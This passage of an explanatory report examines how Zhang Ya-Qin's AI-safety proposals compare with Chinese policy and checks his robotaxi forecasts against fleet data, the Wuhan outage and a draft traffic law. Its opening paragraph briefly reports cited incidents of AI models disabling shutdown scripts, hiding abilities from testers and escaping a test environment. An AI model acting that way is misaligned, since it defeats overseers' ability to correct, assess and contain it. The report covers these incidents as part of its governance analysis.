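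TC260's treatment of this danger became more practical. Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and that its first principle for trustworthy AI is that humans keep the final decision. In version 3.0, the committee says AI may already be starting to speed up its own improvement. It also cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. These incidents gave officials a reason to worry about loss of control that did not depend on the work of Zhang or IDAIS.

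Official documents also use the term "red line", but in other senses. The agent guidelines include clear red lines among their basic principles. In a state television interview reposted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said that Framework 3.0 draws red lines around downloading and using open-source models. Those red lines restrict what people do with a model, whereas Zhang's restrict what an AI system may do.

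China's most authoritative plan, the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, is less specific. It provides for algorithm registration, security assessments and risk management over the whole life of an AI system. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) examines all 30 mentions of AI in the plan and reports no red lines, no share of spending for safety research, and no concrete risks other than data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

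Official Chinese policy has no equivalent of Zhang's 10 percent. The Action Plan calls in general terms for more investment in research and development and for AI that people can interpret, which partly matches how he wanted the money spent. But the plan sets no minimum share and does not say who must pay.

Official policy on international coordination resembles Zhang's proposal but predates it. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, traces Chinese interest in such cooperation back to at least 2017. In Framework 3.0, TC260 recommends aligning technical standards across countries, as Zhang did. It also names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a forum for cooperation, whereas Zhang named no forum.

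### Who influenced the policy

Similarities in wording and timing cannot show that Zhang influenced these policies. He and officials may have drawn on the same sources, or he may have repeated ideas already common in Beijing. Stronger evidence would be officials adopting a proposal distinctive to him. His most distinctive proposals are the 10 percent share and an owner for every robot, and neither has become a rule. Labels, tiers and international cooperation had many supporters, so their adoption is weak evidence of his influence.

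Accounts of how the policy came about give the credit to other people. Singer and colleagues studied the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities and research institutes launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its main job is to represent China abroad, though it also advises the government. The study draws on dozens of interviews and profiles four people who helped to build the association:

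- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019.
- Andrew Yao, Zhang's fellow founder of IDAIS, has received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping.
- Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the body that in 2021 published ethical norms under which AI must always remain under human control.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee that helps to shape AI governance policy.

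Zhang appears in the study only as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. Sheehan and Singer do not mention him in their account of Framework 2.0, which they describe as the joint work of government-linked technical bodies, laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The official announcement of version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two institutions and no individuals. Zhang may have had a private conversation or commented on a draft, but these sources provide no evidence that he did.

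The origin of the Five-Year Plan's language is better documented. AI Safety in China found that the plan's passage on monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely follows Xi's remarks at an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Zheng Nanning was the expert who briefed that session, according to Concordia AI. This does not prove that Zheng supplied the wording, but he is known to have addressed the leadership on AI, and there is no comparable record for Zhang.

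The case for an indirect effect through IDAIS is stronger, because Zhang took part alongside Yao and Xue, who do have access to the government. At its launch, CnAISDA presented an initiative calling for a scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks. The IDAIS participants had used very similar language in Venice five months earlier. CnAISDA also wanted countries to invest more in safety research, though it left out the one-third share that IDAIS had asked for.

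The initiative's link to IDAIS is clearer in the version for foreign readers than in the Chinese text, which Singer and colleagues reproduce. The Chinese passage asks only for early warning about such systems and does not mention "thresholds". Zhang also may not have signed the Venice statement.

Zhang also has a link to the people who write standards through Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Both are on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), as are Yao and Xue. Zhou chairs a standards working group whose vice-chairs come from bodies such as the national computer emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At its first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks. The link gives Zhang a possible channel for his recommendations but does not show that he used it.

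These ideas could also have reached Beijing through channels other than IDAIS. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese experts' concern about catastrophic risks to the late 2010s, before the dialogues began. China took part in the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set risk thresholds. A Chinese industry alliance then wrote its own version of the commitments, which 17 firms signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

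By helping to start the dialogues, Zhang plausibly made it easier for better-connected colleagues to raise extreme risks with the government. Showing that he had more influence than that would take a draft with his comments, a record of a meeting, or an account from an official who took part in the drafting.

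## His views on autonomous driving, checked against events

Zhang attached dates and numbers to his views on driverless cars, so they are easier to check than his recommendations on governance. By late 2026, Chinese companies had thousands of robotaxis (self-driving taxis), many with nobody at the wheel, which fits the general direction of his forecasts. No known public data show that they meet his standard of being ten times as safe as human drivers. The national law on who is responsible for them was still a draft.

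Zhang has chaired the Apollo alliance since 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *张亚勤*, so he had an interest in the industry's success when he made the forecasts. Much of the evidence on whether he was right comes from Baidu, which runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go, and from Baidu's competitors.

### Five views from 2024

In his June 2024 paper, Zhang wrote that driving would be the most important use of physical AI over the next five years, and perhaps the first to pass what he calls the "new Turing test". To pass, a car would have to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers and drive as naturally as an experienced driver.

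He expected generative AI to help with situations so rare that companies have little footage of them, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. A generative model can combine real recordings with invented events, which gives developers more examples for training and testing. He also thought large models could supply some of the common sense a car needs when something unexpected happens. The robotaxi company Pony.ai (小马智行), in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), describes a different technique for the same purpose, in which its driving software practises difficult scenes in simulated traffic and improves by trial and error.

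Zhang also thought cars should combine cameras with other sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. He wanted one model trained end-to-end to replace the many small ones that each handle a single task, and a large model in the cloud to support a fast one in the car. But he thought every car must be able to drive on its own, with roadside equipment and the cloud serving as backup and helping to manage traffic.

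Finally, he forecast that in 2025 driverless cars would drive as well as an experienced human in one large city with complex traffic, which would be their "ChatGPT moment". He also forecast that by 2030, 10 percent of new cars would have Level 4 ability, meaning they would need no human driver within set conditions.

### How to test "ten times safer"

Zhang does not say whether he is counting all crashes, injuries or deaths per kilometre driven. A car could do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a cautious robotaxi that brakes suddenly might cause almost no deaths but often be hit from behind.

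The human baseline is unclear too. Zhang writes that a car ten times as safe as human driving would match a good human driver, which is true only if good drivers are ten times as safe as the average. A fair comparison would also need to cover the same roads, weather and hours, since a robotaxi that avoids difficult roads faces easier conditions than the average driver.

How much driving a test needs depends on which type of event it counts. If a fleet drives a given distance without an event, its true rate is below about three events over that distance, with 95 percent confidence (the "rule of three"). The human rates below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

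| Event | Assumed human rate | Ten times safer | Driving needed with no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 1 per 100,000 km | 1 per 1 million km | 3 million km |
| Injury | 1 per 1 million km | 1 per 10 million km | 30 million km |
| Death | 1 per 100 million km | 1 per 1 billion km | 3 billion km |

Apollo Go covers enough distance for the injury test in one quarter. Its cars drove themselves about 34 million km in the third quarter of 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026). At that pace, the test for deaths would take about 22 years.

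The tests are also harder to pass than they look. One injury would raise the required distance from 30 million km to about 47 million. A fleet exactly ten times as safe as humans would cause an average of three injuries in 30 million km, so it would have only a 5 percent chance of causing none. To pass reliably, a fleet would have to be much safer than Zhang's standard requires.

Insurers' prices give a rough estimate of how safe robotaxis are. Pony.ai reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis now costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a human-driven taxi, down from about 50 percent in 2025. If premiums followed only expected claims, the robotaxis would be two and a half times as safe as human-driven taxis, well short of ten times. But premiums also cover overheads and repairs to expensive sensors, and an insurer may charge extra for an unfamiliar technology or offer a discount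 to win a large customer, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

### The "ChatGPT moment" of 2025

For the 2025 forecast to come true as written, a large, busy city would need a driverless service by the end of that year, with cars that drive as well as an experienced human, though not necessarily ten times as safely. In Zhang's paper, "good driver" (好司机) refers to safety and "experienced driver" (老司机) to a natural driving style. A convincing test would compare robotaxis with experienced taxi drivers on the same routes and count how often each blocked traffic, made a passenger uncomfortable or needed help.

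The forecast looks about half confirmed. The service existed in 2025, and Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of that year, about three times as many as a year earlier. Its largest Chinese service was in Wuhan, where it covered 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). It is unknown whether the cars matched an experienced driver, because no known independent study made the comparison.

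"ChatGPT moment" could also mean sudden mass adoption, and by that standard 2025 was too early. Pony.ai grew fast in 2026, but from a small base. Its passenger fare income in the third quarter was nearly five times that of a year earlier. It had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, and had merged its two Guangzhou service areas into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres. Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高* (2026).

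Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October 2026, but the count includes London, where it was still testing, as well as Dubai, where it carries paying passengers. The business also remains unproven. Pony.ai had an adjusted operating loss of 391 million yuan in the third quarter, and Huxiu notes that the company's cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen each cover their own costs but do not yet pay for research or expansion.

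### The failure in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars reportedly stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, stranding passengers (AI Incident Database's *Entity: Baidu*). Police reported no injuries. Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that China was again authorising robotaxis after a suspension of several months. By 3 August, passengers could again call cars in three Wuhan districts, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily described this as a partial return, mostly on suburban roads with simpler traffic.

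The failure is more relevant to Zhang's view that every car must be able to drive on its own than to his forecast for 2025, which it does not refute because it came three months after that year ended. An ifeng column, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the failure to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud, which triggered a safety routine that stopped the cars where they were. If that is right, the cars relied on the cloud for something they should have managed alone, such as pulling over. But police initially reported only a system fault, and FintecDaily wrote in September that the company had still not disclosed the cause.

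According to the same column, drafters finished a mandatory national standard in June 2026 and sent it for approval. The standard would require a car to cope by itself when communications are unstable or remote help fails, which is close to what Zhang had recommended.

What happened in Wuhan also shows a weakness in any safety standard based on events per kilometre. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but one software fault can stop a hundred cars at once and block the road for ambulances. This could happen even with a fleet that causes a tenth as many injuries as human drivers.

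### Ten percent of new cars by 2030

Zhang's forecast that 10 percent of new cars will be Level 4 depends on the cars people buy for themselves, because robotaxis alone will not reach that share. In a market of 20 million new cars a year, somewhat smaller than China's, 10 percent would be 2 million cars a year. Pony.ai and WeRide together had about 4,600 vehicles at their latest counts.

Those cars are only beginning to reach Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, neither of which would count towards the 10 percent. They come from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand and are approved for specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

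Zhang's figure of 10 percent is far easier to reach if "Level 4 ability" includes driverless parking than if the car must carry its owner across a city. He Xiaopeng, who heads the carmaker Xpeng, included driverless parking among the Level 4 functions he planned to explore by 2026, according to China Daily's *AI expected to accelerate self-driving tech* (2025). Zhang does not say which definition he is using, or whether the figure is for China or the world. The forecast is still open, with about four years left.

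### Who answers for the car

China's Road Traffic Safety Law took effect in 2004 and assumes a human driver. In 2022, Baidu's Robin Li, then a CPPCC member, proposed speeding up the law's revision, according to China Daily's *Suggestions and proposals from tech entrepreneurs* (2022). Li also wanted local governments to allow cars without a safety supervisor on board, which would have directly helped Baidu. Zhang had left Baidu three years earlier, and no known evidence connects him with the proposal.

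Others were still asking for similar changes in March 2025. Feng Xingya, chairman of the carmaker GAC and an NPC deputy, wanted the revised law to clarify liability. Another deputy, Lei Jun of Xiaomi, wanted a national system for testing self-driving cars, and the CPPCC member Wang Xianjin called for faster work on rules for commercial use.

A year later, the CPPCC member Jiang Haoran complained in China Electronics News (2026) that the law still lagged behind the technology and that the limits on large-scale commercial service were unclear. Jiang wanted numerical criteria for how far a service could expand and a law giving self-driving systems a legal status. Zhang Tao, a CPPCC member who heads a BMW Brilliance factory, asked for tiered safety certification and stronger rules on liability and insurance (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

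Regulators acted sooner on advertising. In April 2025, weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems can do. Drivers who believe the car is driving itself may stop watching the road.

The legislature's Standing Committee took up the wider questions on 25 August 2026, when it began a first reading of a revised traffic law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles (Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The public had 30 days from 28 August to comment (the Yangtse Evening Post's *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布* (2026)), and no second reading is known. The table draws on The Beijing News's *道路交通安全法拟修订* (2026) and Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026).

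| Question | Answer in the draft | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Which self-driving cars may use the road? | Registered cars that have passed a test on traffic rules | Jiang's criteria for expanding commercial services |
| Who answers for a traffic violation? | The manufacturer or importer while self-driving is active | Responsibility while car and person hand over control |
| Who must prove the cause? | The manufacturer or importer, if it denies that self-driving was involved | How long to keep data and how to prevent tampering |
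| Who pays a victim? | Compulsory insurance, with details left to the State Council | Civil compensation and product liability |
| What may companies advertise? | Nothing false or exaggerated about self-driving | How strictly regulators will enforce this |

Reports differ on how much the draft settles. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) describes it as moving liability for violations and crashes to the carmaker while Level 3 functions are active. But Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that they do not fully cover compensation, product liability or criminal liability. Zheng's narrower reading fits the reported wording better. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the manufacturer is responsible for the traffic violation, but the draft does not clearly specify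 who pays for any losses above the compulsory insurance.

The handover problem is especially serious at Level 3. Suppose a car asks the person to take over and hits someone two seconds later, before the person has reacted. Responsibility for the violation would depend on whether the system was still active, and the carmaker designs both the system and its data records. Zheng warned that a carmaker could switch the system off or tamper with it to avoid liability.

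The draft comes closer than any other known Chinese text to Zhang Ya-Qin's principle that a machine must have an answerable owner. It makes the manufacturer or importer answerable rather than the car's owner or user, a point Zhang left open. The legal scholar Zheng Zhifeng defends this choice in China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026), arguing that it makes little sense to look for fault in a driver when the system is driving. The manufacturer is also better placed than a passenger to correct the software. But once a person switches self-driving off, the ordinary rules for drivers apply again, so the answerable party can change mid-trip.

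Robotaxis complicate the choice to hold manufacturers responsible. Pony.ai developed its newest models with BAIC, GAC and Toyota, so one company may build the car while another supplies the software that drives it. As reported, the draft names manufacturers and importers but not software suppliers or taxi operators. A carmaker could therefore be held responsible for a decision made by Pony.ai's software, unless its contract with Pony.ai passes the cost back.
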